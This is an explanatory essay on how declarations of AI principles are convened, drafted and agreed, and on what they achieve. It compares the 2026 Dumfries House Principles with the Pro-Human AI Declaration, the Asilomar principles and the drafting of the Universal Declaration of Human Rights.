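# Drafting a shared declaration of principles for human-centred AI, and what such declarations have achieved

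## What a declaration of principles is and how it can change behaviour

A declaration of principles is a published text in which companies, governments, scientists or civil groups state how people should develop and use a technology, usually without legal force. Declarations about AI have appeared steadily since 2017, when a conference of researchers in California produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The newest are the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published on 4 December 2026 after a private meeting between King Charles and AI leaders (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The people who write such texts seldom claim to be making law, but they hope that developers and governments will act differently after agreeing to them. Whether anybody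 does is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

### Declarations, commitments, soft law, treaties and laws

Newspapers use "declaration", "pledge" and "agreement" almost interchangeably, but the differences decide who can complain, and to whom, when somebody ignores the text.

A declaration states shared values or beliefs. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). A commitment, or pledge, is narrower because a named party promises to do or not do a specific thing. At the Bletchley summit, South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months, a promise that was easy to check.

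Most declarations are soft law, meaning norms that states or organisations agree to without making them legally enforceable. The usual AI example is the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), all 38 members and eight other states have signed up, and they are expected to do their best to follow the principles but have no legal duty to do so. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also counts technical standards and certification schemes as soft law, and notes that soft-law efforts have developed faster than binding laws and now outnumber them.

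A treaty binds states under international law only after they ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. By March 2026, 18 countries and the EU had signed it, but it was not yet binding on any of them. A law doesn't need the consent of the people it governs. For example, the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether or not they agree with it, and regulators can fine those that break it.

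These labels describe little beyond legal status. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by their formal status and explicitly not by their practical effect. It leaves out voluntary codes unless those who adhere to them gain a formal presumption that they meet an existing legal duty. Lawmakers can use such a presumption to give a voluntary text some of the force of a statute.

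A non-binding text can be a deliberate choice. The legal scholar Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that governments write undemanding treaties because they worry about being in breach, and that they sometimes commit to more when the text is not binding. The states around the North Sea, for example, made non-binding commitments to cut major pollutants by specific percentages, going well beyond their binding commitments, and later made some of those cuts binding. However, avoiding a legal obligation makes a state's commitment less credible. Raustiala also cautions that the evidence is not robust, and adds that non-binding commitments seem to work best where governments regularly review one another's progress.

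### What "human-centred" covers

Almost every recent AI declaration contains the phrase "human-centred" or "human-centric". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term alongside "trustworthy and responsible" in a passage that goes on to mention human rights and fundamental freedoms. Nobody objects to the term when it is left this general, but drafters disagree about what it means in detail and have defined it in at least four ways.

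One reading of "human-centred" is that humans stay in control. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for humans to be able to understand, guide and override AI systems, for an off-switch on powerful ones, and for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Governments more often read the term as being about rights. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2025), an intergovernmental body, asks its member states for a "human rights-based" approach while allowing for national differences. A third reading is economic. Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) says a "truly human-centric approach" includes funding for training, education and social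 protection, so that workers do not suffer for progress as they did in earlier industrial revolutions. A fourth reading concerns relationships, and here *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for AI to be kept from supplanting family, friendship and faith communities, and for companies to be barred from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots.

An ordinary case can satisfy one of these readings and violate another. A police force that scans every face at a demonstration may have its software under full human control and still violate the rights of everyone present. An insurer can replace its claims clerks with a model that its managers can switch off at any time. An adult who prefers a chatbot's company to his neighbours' is exercising a liberty that the Pro-Human text protects in one section but treats as a concern in another.

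Even the term "control" is imprecise. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the Dumfries House text requires humans always to be in control of the technology, whereas Constantin describes humans staying accountable when the stakes are highest. Someone accountable for a decision may only have to answer for it afterwards, without the power to stop it that control would give. A company could therefore accept a requirement for human accountability but refuse one for human control.

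### The race between developers

Declarations on AI address companies that compete with one another, which explains much of what the companies will and will not sign. Suppose a developer has finished a new model and could spend three more months testing it. If it waits and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, investors, researchers and influence over how the technology develops. Its managers cannot see what the rivals are doing, so they assume the rivals will hurry, and the rivals assume the same about them. All of them may then test less than they would if they were sure the others would wait, even if none of them is reckless or insincere. At the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that developers need "time and space to get the science right" and that the window for it is shrinking. Competition takes that time away, and a list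 of shared values will not change this unless it also changes what each company expects the others to do.

### How a text without legal force can have effects

The most modest effect of a declaration is to give people a common reference point. If their employer has signed one, a safety engineer and a sales director can argue about whether a release meets a particular clause instead of whether safety matters. The DCO offers its principles to member states as a "shared foundation" in roughly this sense. Evidence of this effect would be minutes or testimony showing that people cited the clause while making a decision, and that the decision differed from earlier ones of the same kind. A mention in the annual report would not be enough. Having too many reference points defeats the purpose. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* criticises overlapping and competing soft-law efforts, and *Artificial intelligence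 and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025) gives the example of a start-up that has a medical-diagnosis model and cannot tell which of several guidance documents takes precedence.

A declaration can also put a subject on governments' agendas and keep it there. Europe's 1979 convention on air pollution across borders was a treaty, but the political scientist Marc Levy, whose study Raustiala describes, found that its weak rules worked by persuasion rather than legal force. They kept acid rain high on governments' agendas. Germany also learned from a joint monitoring programme that acid rain from abroad was damaging its territory, and afterwards it favoured stricter rules. Signs that an AI declaration was having a similar effect would be new meetings, budget lines and staff posts, with more of them in governments that signed than in those that did not. Timing alone would be weak evidence,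 because governments often sign a declaration after an accident has already made the subject urgent, and the accident may have caused the changes.

A declaration can also supply wording for later documents, because borrowing existing text is easier than writing new text. The G20 group of large economies built its AI recommendation on the OECD's principles. The headings of Brazil's national AI strategy, as reproduced in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, include the OECD phrase "human-centred values and fairness". A resolution introduced in California's legislature repeats the 23 Asilomar principles, according to the copy on LegiScan, a database of American bills. But none of these documents is a statute. Showing that a declaration shaped binding law would require a distinctive phrase or definition in a binding rule, drafting papers that name its origin, and some reason to think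 the drafters would otherwise have written something else. Shared words such as "transparency" and "accountability" are too common to count. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) credits China's non-binding governance principles with an indirect influence on the country's legislative agenda, but only in passing and without evidence of this kind.

Critics can use a declaration as a standard to hold its signatories to. Levy called this "tote-board diplomacy" in the case of acid rain, after the racecourse board that shows running totals, because the rules made public which governments had accepted a standard and which were falling short. Acid rain from abroad did little damage in Britain, but campaigners there used the convention's emission targets against their own government, and its policy shifted. Breaches helped the campaigners by giving them something definite to point at. This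 depended on a government that responds to public pressure. For a company, the pressure would have to come from staff, customers or investors who care. Evidence of this effect would be a critic quoting a specific clause, a signatory then changing course, and non-signatories under similar criticism changing more slowly or not at all. Loose wording prevents this from the start. Signatories of the Pro-Human declaration agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, so any of them can disown any single line.

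Some declarations lead to new institutions, which can go on working after the press has lost interest. The evidence would be a body with staff, a budget and powers, whose founding papers refer to the declaration and which nobody had planned beforehand. Britain's AI Safety Institute does not meet the last condition, because the prime minister announced it the week before the Bletchley Declaration.

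Finally, a public promise can expose a company to claims of deception. Breaking a voluntary pledge is not usually unlawful in itself, but misleading customers may be. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive statements that matter to buyers, even if the company was not obliged to make them. If a company announces that outside testers examine every model before release, but none do, the announcement becomes evidence of deception. A promise to respect human dignity could hardly serve as such evidence, because nobody can show that it is false. Signs that this route works would include a regulator's complaint or court ruling that relies on the pledge, or internal papers in which lawyers insist that the firm do what it announced. The same legal risk also gives lawyers a reason to advise the company to promise less when they review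 the draft before it signs.

### How a declaration can do harm

A signatory may gain goodwill from regulators, recruits and customers without changing anything it does. Vague texts make this easy. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* observes that many ethics codes demand "algorithmic transparency" but omit audit procedures and any threshold for escalating a problem, which leaves compliance staff without instructions. A signatory that changes nothing also makes the signature less meaningful for companies that spent money on keeping their word. This harm would be evident if signatories won contracts or lighter scrutiny because of the text while their practices matched those of companies that never signed.

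It is harder to establish that declarations delay legislation. A voluntary pledge gives a minister a reason to postpone a bill, and companies that would rather avoid the bill have a reason to offer the pledge. But the evidence tends to be ambiguous, as it is in Canada. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that after the country's proposed AI statute stalled, the government seemed to settle on softer instruments, including a voluntary code of conduct. The code may have filled the gap, or it may have made the lack of a statute easier to accept. Telling these apart would require evidence that ministers or lobbyists cited the code as grounds for dropping the bill, and that the bill otherwise had a fair chance of passing.

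Soft law plausibly speeds up the adoption of binding rules. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* describes such texts as "proto-statutes" that accustom companies to coming duties and train the auditors and lawyers who will enforce them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects them to build momentum towards treaties, but it relies on analogies with an American vaccine programme and an arms-export arrangement, which are weak guides to how companies hoping to avoid a statute will behave.

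### Uptake, compliance and effect

People who call a declaration a success may mean any of three things. Uptake is who signed the text or copied it. Compliance is whether the signatories do what it asks. Effect is whether they do it because of the text. Raustiala separates the last two sharply. For most of their history, he notes, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect and almost nobody's behaviour changed. (Some of the compliance was fiction as well, since the Soviet Union systematically falsified its figures.)

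*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why states often comply with agreements that barely change their behaviour. It imagines a school-board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. States likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with. The paper therefore argues for measuring an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

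An invented example shows how a pledge's effect can differ from its uptake and compliance. Ten of the twelve companies that build frontier models sign a pledge to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release, which all ten already do. A year later, an inspector finds that all ten still do. Uptake is ten out of twelve and compliance is 100 per cent, but the pledge has had no effect. In a second case, only five of the twelve sign a stricter pledge to publish the results of outside tests within 30 days, which none of them had done before. After a year, two of the five publish, one of which would have done so anyway because a large customer demanded it. Uptake is poor and compliance is only 40 per cent, but this pledge has changed one company's behaviour and so has had more effect than the first.

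Most drivers exceed speed limits, but a limit can still restrain a few. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months, according to research that Raustiala cites.

Nobody can observe what signatories would have done without the declaration, so any measure of its effect is an estimate. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or a projection of the earlier trend as a baseline. If outside testing was already spreading by one company a year, researchers who use the signing-day baseline will count that growth as an effect of the declaration, even though it would have happened anyway. They can also compare signatories with companies that did not sign, but this is imperfect too, because the companies keenest on testing are the most likely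 to sign and would probably have tested more anyway.

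## Choosing who convenes, who drafts and who signs

The organisers of a declaration settle much of its content before drafting begins. They choose a convener, the person or body that invites the others and hosts the talks. They also decide whom to invite, whether to hold the talks in public, and what it will mean for a participant to support the finished text. Most of these choices are hard to reverse. A company that wasn't invited is unlikely to feel bound by the result, and a participant who came for a private conversation may be annoyed to find her employer listed as a signatory.

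Conveners also decide what the talks cover and what they leave out. St George's House, which hosts private discussions at Windsor Castle, held a consultation on AI in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. According to its final report, *AI* (2023), the four working groups dealt with misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and law-making and regulation. The organisers deliberately omitted bias and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future), although they acknowledged that bias was relevant to the subjects they had kept. Four subjects were enough for a two-day meeting, but leaving out existential risk meant that guests would not come away with a principle on human extinction.

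Two declarations from 2026 show how much it matters who is invited. AI companies took part in the talks that led to the Dumfries House Principles, while the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration drew up its demands without them.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In mid-September 2026 King Charles received AI leaders at Dumfries House, the Scottish estate where his charity, the King's Foundation, is based. About 60 people from the technology sector came, according to an Agence France-Presse report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа за по-добро регулиране*. They included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Faisal (2026) in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed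 With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. They considered whether there was a set of principles that they could collectively champion, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*. The timing helped, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just warned that frontier development should slow down (The National).

The King could not offer his guests contracts or threaten them with laws, so he had to rely on prestige to bring them together. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that an invitation to Buckingham Palace has "a certain sort of cachet", and that Britain has a voice in AI without competing with the United States or China for the lead, ABC News reported. James Arroyo, the director of the Ditchley Foundation, credited the whole gathering to the King's "unique convening power", though he had reason to be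 generous because his foundation organised the meeting. The same prestige limits what a royal convener can ask for. The monarch can bring people together because he stands apart from party politics, as an earlier version of the Associated Press report, carried by WSOC-TV, points out, so he could hardly campaign for a particular bill.

Ditchley ran confidential talks through the autumn to turn the September conversation into a text. The King took no part in them. At the launch he said he had heard that there was robust debate and sometimes disagreement, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli*, which relays the BBC. Reports differ on who wrote the principles. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) credits Ditchley, with drafting help from the companies, while The National says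 the executives "have forged" them.

Confidential talks appeal to companies because an executive can admit that a rival's proposal is reasonable, or that her own company could accept a stricter clause, without investors hearing about it. But outsiders cannot tell who argued for a strong clause and who had it removed. The King mentioned disagreement, but the press reports leave out what it was about.

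The Ditchley Foundation usually hosts discussions that don't need to produce an agreed text. It published the summary of a February 2023 conference, *AI and creative destruction* (2023), as "A Note by the Director", which reads as one person's account of what others said. According to its programme, a Ditchley event on AI and national security would give an invited audience the main findings and "conclusions (if any)", under a house rule called the Ditchley Rule. This is a sensible way to get people to speak candidly, because it commits nobody to anything, but a declaration needs those same people to support a text publicly afterwards.

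The document from the autumn talks is five pages long, according to Faisal. Its ten headings are general, and few readers would object to most of them, as Thesis9 observes. One presents AI as an essential engine of human progress. Others call for prudence at the frontier, AI that serves people and the environment, accountability from those who hold power, and human accountability where the stakes are "ultimate". Another extends the principles to the physical world, which Faisal takes to mean robots and self-driving cars. The rest concern safe, honest and transparent design, a fair division of AI's benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education for young and disadvantaged people.

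The text under the headings is more specific. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports a set of "practical implications" for each principle. Under the accountability principle, anyone affected by a high-stakes decision involving AI, for example in health, justice, education or security, should have a human to appeal to. Faisal adds that a human must make any decision to kill or convict somebody, or to deny them care or freedom. The Agence France-Presse report in 24 Chasa mentions rigorous tests before companies deploy new models, international red lines (especially on biological weapons), and more investment in safety as AI systems increasingly train themselves. It also mentions a clause that no person, company or state should gain unlimited power over others through unchecked control of AI. Other passages cover protecting children and vulnerable adults from manipulation, young people's entry-level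 jobs, and the backlash against data centres. The drafters warn that data centre projects built without involving local communities may not last, politically or environmentally.

These details partly resolve the difference between human control and human accountability. The heading uses the word "accountability", but a rule that a human must decide whether to convict someone requires human control. The position is less clear for the most capable models. According to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, told reporters that the principles require AI to be constrained so that it cannot escape. That was a guest's spoken summary, and the other reports contain no clause with that wording.

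Ditchley did not want the text to prescribe a regulatory system, and it left open philosophical questions such as what form AI will ultimately take. Hassabis gave his own answer to that question at the launch, where he argued for building AI as "the ultimate tool for science and human progress" and against building a fully autonomous or conscious entity. Because the text does not address the question, he could take this position without asking anyone else to share it.

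The launch on 4 December was a reception at Buckingham Palace. Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended, as did people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. LBC also lists Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, the Vatican's ambassador to Britain, and the head of the prime minister's AI taskforce. Attending the reception is not evidence of having worked on the text. The King told the guests that the principles were not "the final word" and that he hoped they would help people turn principle into practice. The Times nicknamed the document "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the charter of 1215. Thesis9 objects that Magna Carta was a negotiated settlement with real consequences for the parties, whereas no body checks whether companies follow the Dumfries House text.

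Criticism at the launch was fairly mild. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles. But he argued that recent cyber-attacks and threats to encryption show that AI companies cannot go on as if they alone decide what happens, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in Ghana's The New Statesman. Antena 3 adds that he mocked governments for responding to AI incidents by offering developers tax breaks and sites for data centres. His criticism was therefore aimed mainly at governments that leave the companies in charge. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the text, but said engineers still have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems as they change, and be equipped to step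 in when something goes wrong. Burnham is approaching governments separately, and hopes for a global agreement that leaders can ratify at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### Whether anybody signed the Dumfries House text

Published accounts describe the companies' role differently. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the text, as do The New Statesman and the BBC report that Antena 3 relays. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) uses the weaker phrase "developed with". Constantin, who attributes the list of participants to Ditchley, says people from the companies worked on the principles. Thesis9 makes the strongest claim, saying that the companies put their names to the statement and calling them signatories.

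There was almost certainly no formal signing. Faisal reports that the document carries no list of signatories, and none of the outlets that report an agreement names an officer who signed the text or a board that adopted it. The evidence supports only the claim that employees of six companies took part in private talks and that some of them praised the result in public.

The difference would matter in a dispute. Suppose one of the six sells a hospital a system that turns patients away without letting them appeal to a human. Thesis9 predicts that critics could then expose the gap between what the company signed up to and what it did. But the company could reply that it had sent someone to a private discussion and had never adopted the document. OpenAI would find this a little harder, because critics could quote George Osborne, who runs its work with national governments and used the launch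 to declare that developers have a responsibility to ensure "that people are always in control".

The guests' rank also matters, because some employees can commit their company while others can only report back to it. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, to Scotland and its regional policy leader, Liam Booth-Smith, to the palace, according to The National. OpenAI's named representatives were its finance chief and then Osborne. Several outlets describe Hassabis as the head of Google DeepMind, but The National reports that he had stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and was now its chair. Huang was the only serving chief executive among the technology executives named in the reports, and his company mainly sells the chips that others use to train their models. About 60 people were in the room in September, so more senior guests may have gone unreported. But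 according to the public record, nobody then running a frontier developer attended the meeting that began the principles or helped to launch them.

Another risk is that famous guests can bring their own controversies into the coverage. The day before the launch, Senator Jack Reed told Huang at a hearing in Washington that nobody could trust him to tell the truth, and The New Statesman and Antena 3 covered the row in the same articles as the principles.

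### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration grew out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning non-profit that publishes it, assembled a politically mixed coalition of supporters and left out AI developers. Its demands fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentrations of power, protecting human experience (including family life and childhood), preserving individual liberty, and holding AI companies responsible for what they build.

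A coalition of this kind is useful for putting pressure on legislators, because a member of Congress will find it harder to dismiss a letter that her own voters have signed than one signed only by the other party's supporters. The organisers needed demands that people who disagree about taxation, religion and the size of the state could all accept, and protecting children from manipulative chatbots is a good candidate. They also made signing easy. Although the demands are firm, signatories endorse only the spirit of the text, so a trade unionist and a conservative pastor can both sign while disliking different lines.

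The campaign continued after publication with polling, advertising and a petition, which are ways of reaching voters and, through them, politicians. These methods suit the central demand, a ban on superintelligence, because only governments could stop every company from building it. If OpenAI alone gave up the attempt, its competitors could carry on. The absence of developers in New Orleans therefore matters less for that demand.

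The absence of developers matters more for some of the other demands. The declaration requires powerful systems to have an off-switch, which would have to work even when copies of a model are running in many data centres at once. A developer at the meeting could have explained which versions of the requirement are feasible today. She might also have used her expertise to persuade the group to drop the requirement, which is a fair reason for not inviting her.

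### How the developers' presence affected the two texts

A convener who includes the developers gains access to the people who must act, but usually has to accept softer wording. A convener who leaves them out can demand more, but of people who took no part. The two declarations fit this pattern well, both on the most capable systems and on children. The Pro-Human coalition wants a ban on superintelligence, at least for now. The Dumfries House participants settled on prudence, testing and red lines, and the reports mention no clause that would stop a developer from training a more powerful model. On children, the Pro-Human declaration would bar companies from exploiting a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot, while the Dumfries House text, as reported, recognises that children need particular protection from manipulation.

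Elsewhere, the Dumfries House text is about as strong as a campaigner could want. It allows only humans to decide to kill, convict or withhold care, and it opposes unchecked power. But these clauses place fairly little burden on the companies in the room. Armies, courts and hospitals would have to follow the first, although some of the six companies sell to them, and any company can condemn unchecked power with a competitor in mind. The drafters added qualifiers when they reached the developers' own liability. In the wording that The National quotes, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and a defence lawyer could use both "proportionate" and "foreseeable" to argue for less liability.

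This pattern is consistent with the developers having weakened the clauses that affected them most, but it doesn't prove that they did. The convener could explain it equally well, since Ditchley did not aim to design regulation and a British king cannot head a campaign for a ban. "Proportionate" may also be the right word, because a developer cannot foresee every way a customer will use a model. A researcher would need to compare successive drafts to find out who softened what, but the talks were confidential.

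Access also had not produced anything visible by the launch. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions of values, Khaleej Times reported, and he called for far more money and talent for safety research. Neither he nor Osborne is reported to have announced a change in what his company does. Access still has a potential advantage, because Google could decide next week to guarantee a human appeal in every medical product it sells without a vote in any parliament, whereas the Pro-Human coalition has to win over legislators first.

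Ditchley's list of participants, which may be incomplete, also does not include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. An American company that is rushing because it fears those rivals would have learned nothing at Dumfries House to reassure it.

### Questions to settle before sending invitations

- Who has to act for the text to work? If the answer is a legislature, a convener can do without the developers and should look for people whom legislators listen to. If it is the developers, the convener needs guests who can commit them. A head of policy may be the best person to argue over wording, but somebody with authority over training and release should approve the result.

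- What can this convener not ask for? A monarch cannot lobby for a bill, a campaign group will struggle to attract the companies it campaigns against, and guests will suspect a company that convenes its own competitors of writing rules to suit itself. It may help to separate the host from the drafter, as happened at Dumfries House, provided that everyone knows which of them decides the final wording.

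- Which subjects are off the table, and who took them off? Organisers who omit a subject should state this in the published text, as St George's House did in its report. Otherwise readers may assume that the guests discussed it and found nothing to worry about.

- Which absent competitor would give the guests an excuse to do nothing? It is worth asking each company privately before the guest list is final. If three of them name the same rival, its absence is a bigger problem than the absence of another well-wisher.

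- How long will the talks stay confidential, and what will the organisers publish afterwards? They could keep the speakers' names private for good and still release an early draft beside the final one. Guests need to hear about this before they speak.

- What exactly will the organisers claim about the guests? "Took part in the talks", "supports the text" and "will carry out the fourth principle by June" are three different claims, and a newspaper will print all of them as "agreed". The invitation should contain the sentence that the organisers intend to publish, and should make clear whether it refers to the guest personally or to her employer.

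- Will the organisers publish if an important guest refuses to support the text? If they have already booked a palace and invited a prime minister, the last company to hold out can ask for almost any change. They are in a stronger position if they decide in advance which clauses they will not trade for a famous name, and tell the guests at the start.

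## Getting from many views to one agreed text

After the guests accept, someone has to turn their views into sentences that most of them will support. Some organisers collect candidate principles and hold a vote on each. Others have one editor revise a draft after each round of comments, or consult the public before settling the wording. The engineers who write internet standards avoid voting and try to answer every objection. A group of theologians in Oxford keeps its text on a website where anyone can propose a change. The procedure determines how many people, and which ones, must object to a sentence before it changes.

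### Voting on a list of candidates

The Future of Life Institute chose the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 by vote. The organisers first listed the opinions in existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, and merged the overlapping ones into draft principles. They surveyed the participants and revised the list heavily before the conference began. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles and proposed improvements, several new principles and, in some cases, rival versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants about every version. At least 90 per cent of them supported each of the 23 principles in the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

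This is a quick way to produce a list of popular principles. It also favours mild wording, because every specific detail gives somebody a reason to vote no, and 11 people in 100 can block a principle. The institute's account gives neither the number of voters nor the split between academics and company employees. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts attendance at over 1,000, but other accounts suggest little more than 100. The paper's main objection is that the conference was invitation-only, so the people who develop AI could set the terms on which everyone else would debate it. The 90 per cent describes opinion among the invited guests only.

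Signing was a separate step, and anyone could do it. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, which adds up to the 5,720 signatures shown on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Most of these people had no say in the wording and could only accept or reject the whole list. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though he was bothered by the principle that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

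At least nine in ten participants, some of them from industry, supported the fifth principle, on competition: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't specify which teams or standards it means, or who would check, and it did not visibly slow the race between developers. In March 2023 the institute wrote in an open letter that developers were in an "out-of-control race" and asked them to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The letter cited the Asilomar list, but Blue and Hogan note that it singled out the principle about planning for advanced AI with enough care and resources instead of the one on competition. No major developer announced a pause in response.

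### How a large majority can hide a group that disagrees

Suppose 100 people attend a similar conference: 80 researchers, 10 people from civil society and 10 from trade unions. They vote on a principle that companies may automate any job as long as they offer retraining, and a principle needs at least 90 per cent support to pass. The trade unionists all vote against it and everyone else votes for it, so it passes with exactly 90 per cent. One more vote against would have blocked it. The organisers can truthfully report overwhelming support for a principle about work that every representative of workers rejected.

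The organisers could also require a majority within each group, which for the unions means at least six of the ten. The principle then fails, as it probably should, but the same rule lets five trade unionists block a principle that the other 95 participants support. They might use that power to bargain over an unrelated clause, or the drafters might make the wording so vague that nobody bothers to oppose it. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a group, and treating researchers who work for AI companies as a separate group would give them a veto too.

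Part of the drawback comes from keeping the 90 per cent threshold alongside the group majorities. The organisers could lower the threshold to two-thirds and rely on the group majorities to protect the smaller groups.

| Votes in favour (researchers / civil society / labour) | Total | At least 90% | At least 90%, plus a majority of each group | At least two-thirds, plus a majority of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
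| 80 / 10 / 0 | 90 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 80 / 10 / 5 | 95 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 60 / 6 / 6 | 72 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The last row has the most opponents, but they are a minority in every group. A text that passes this way is more controversial among researchers, but its organisers can more credibly claim agreement across society. An easier option is to keep the simple 90 per cent rule and publish the votes by group. The unions still cannot block anything, but readers can see that they disagreed.

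### Answering objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body behind many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". Pete Resnick explains the method in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014). The chair of a working group asks who cannot accept a proposal, and why. The group must answer each objection, either by changing the text or by explaining why it will not. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if some objectors are still unhappy. Participants sometimes hum to show which option they prefer, but this only tells the chair where to start the discussion. Resnick points out that 100 people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if nobody has answered the objections of the five.

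Under this procedure the ten trade unionists would have no veto, but supporters of a principle would have to answer their objections. If the unionists said that retraining does little for a 62-year-old, the supporters would have to add something for older workers or explain why they refused. The procedure's weakness is that the chair decides when an answer is good enough. Engineers can often settle an argument by checking whether the software works, but no test can show what a company owes an older worker, so a chair whom the unions distrust could close the discussion anyway. The International Organization for Standardization defines consensus more strictly. Under its definition, there is no consensus while any important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. In a text about work, trade unions would presumably count as an important part.

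### One draft and many rounds of comment

Other organisers start from a single draft. Humanists UK drafted the Luxembourg Declaration of July 2025, AI experts commented on an early version, other humanist organisations amended it, and the general assembly of Humanists International adopted it, according to Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). One author can keep ten principles consistent more easily than a conference that votes on them separately. But that author also decides which comments to accept, so people who disagree need a later chance to overrule the author. The general assembly gave the humanists that chance, although members of one movement probably had fewer disagreements than rival companies would.

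The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. In 1947 John Humphrey, a Canadian lawyer who ran the human rights division of the UN Secretariat, compiled an outline of 48 articles from national constitutions and from drafts that governments and private groups had sent in. René Cassin, the French delegate, reorganised and rewrote it. The Commission on Human Rights, which Eleanor Roosevelt chaired, revised the result, sent it to governments for comment, and revised it again in 1948. That autumn a committee of all the member states went through the text article by article in more than 80 meetings and voted on amendments, some of them to a single word. On 10 December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the declaration by 48 votes to none. Six communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa abstained.

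Abstaining let these eight governments withhold their support without stopping the others. The UN also published summaries of the debates, so historians can see who proposed a phrase and who had it removed. Ditchley's talks were confidential, so outsiders have no such record.

### Agreeing on principles without agreeing on reasons

The delegates of 1948 could not have agreed on why people have rights. Johannes Morsink's history of the drafting, *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999), describes the dispute over the first article, which said in draft that nature endows human beings with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted to add that they are created in the image of God, while Belgium wanted to remove the reference to nature. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, argued for leaving out both. The final version says that human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience" and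 lets readers decide who or what endowed them. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled a similar moment at a UNESCO meeting on human rights. When somebody was amazed that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, they replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

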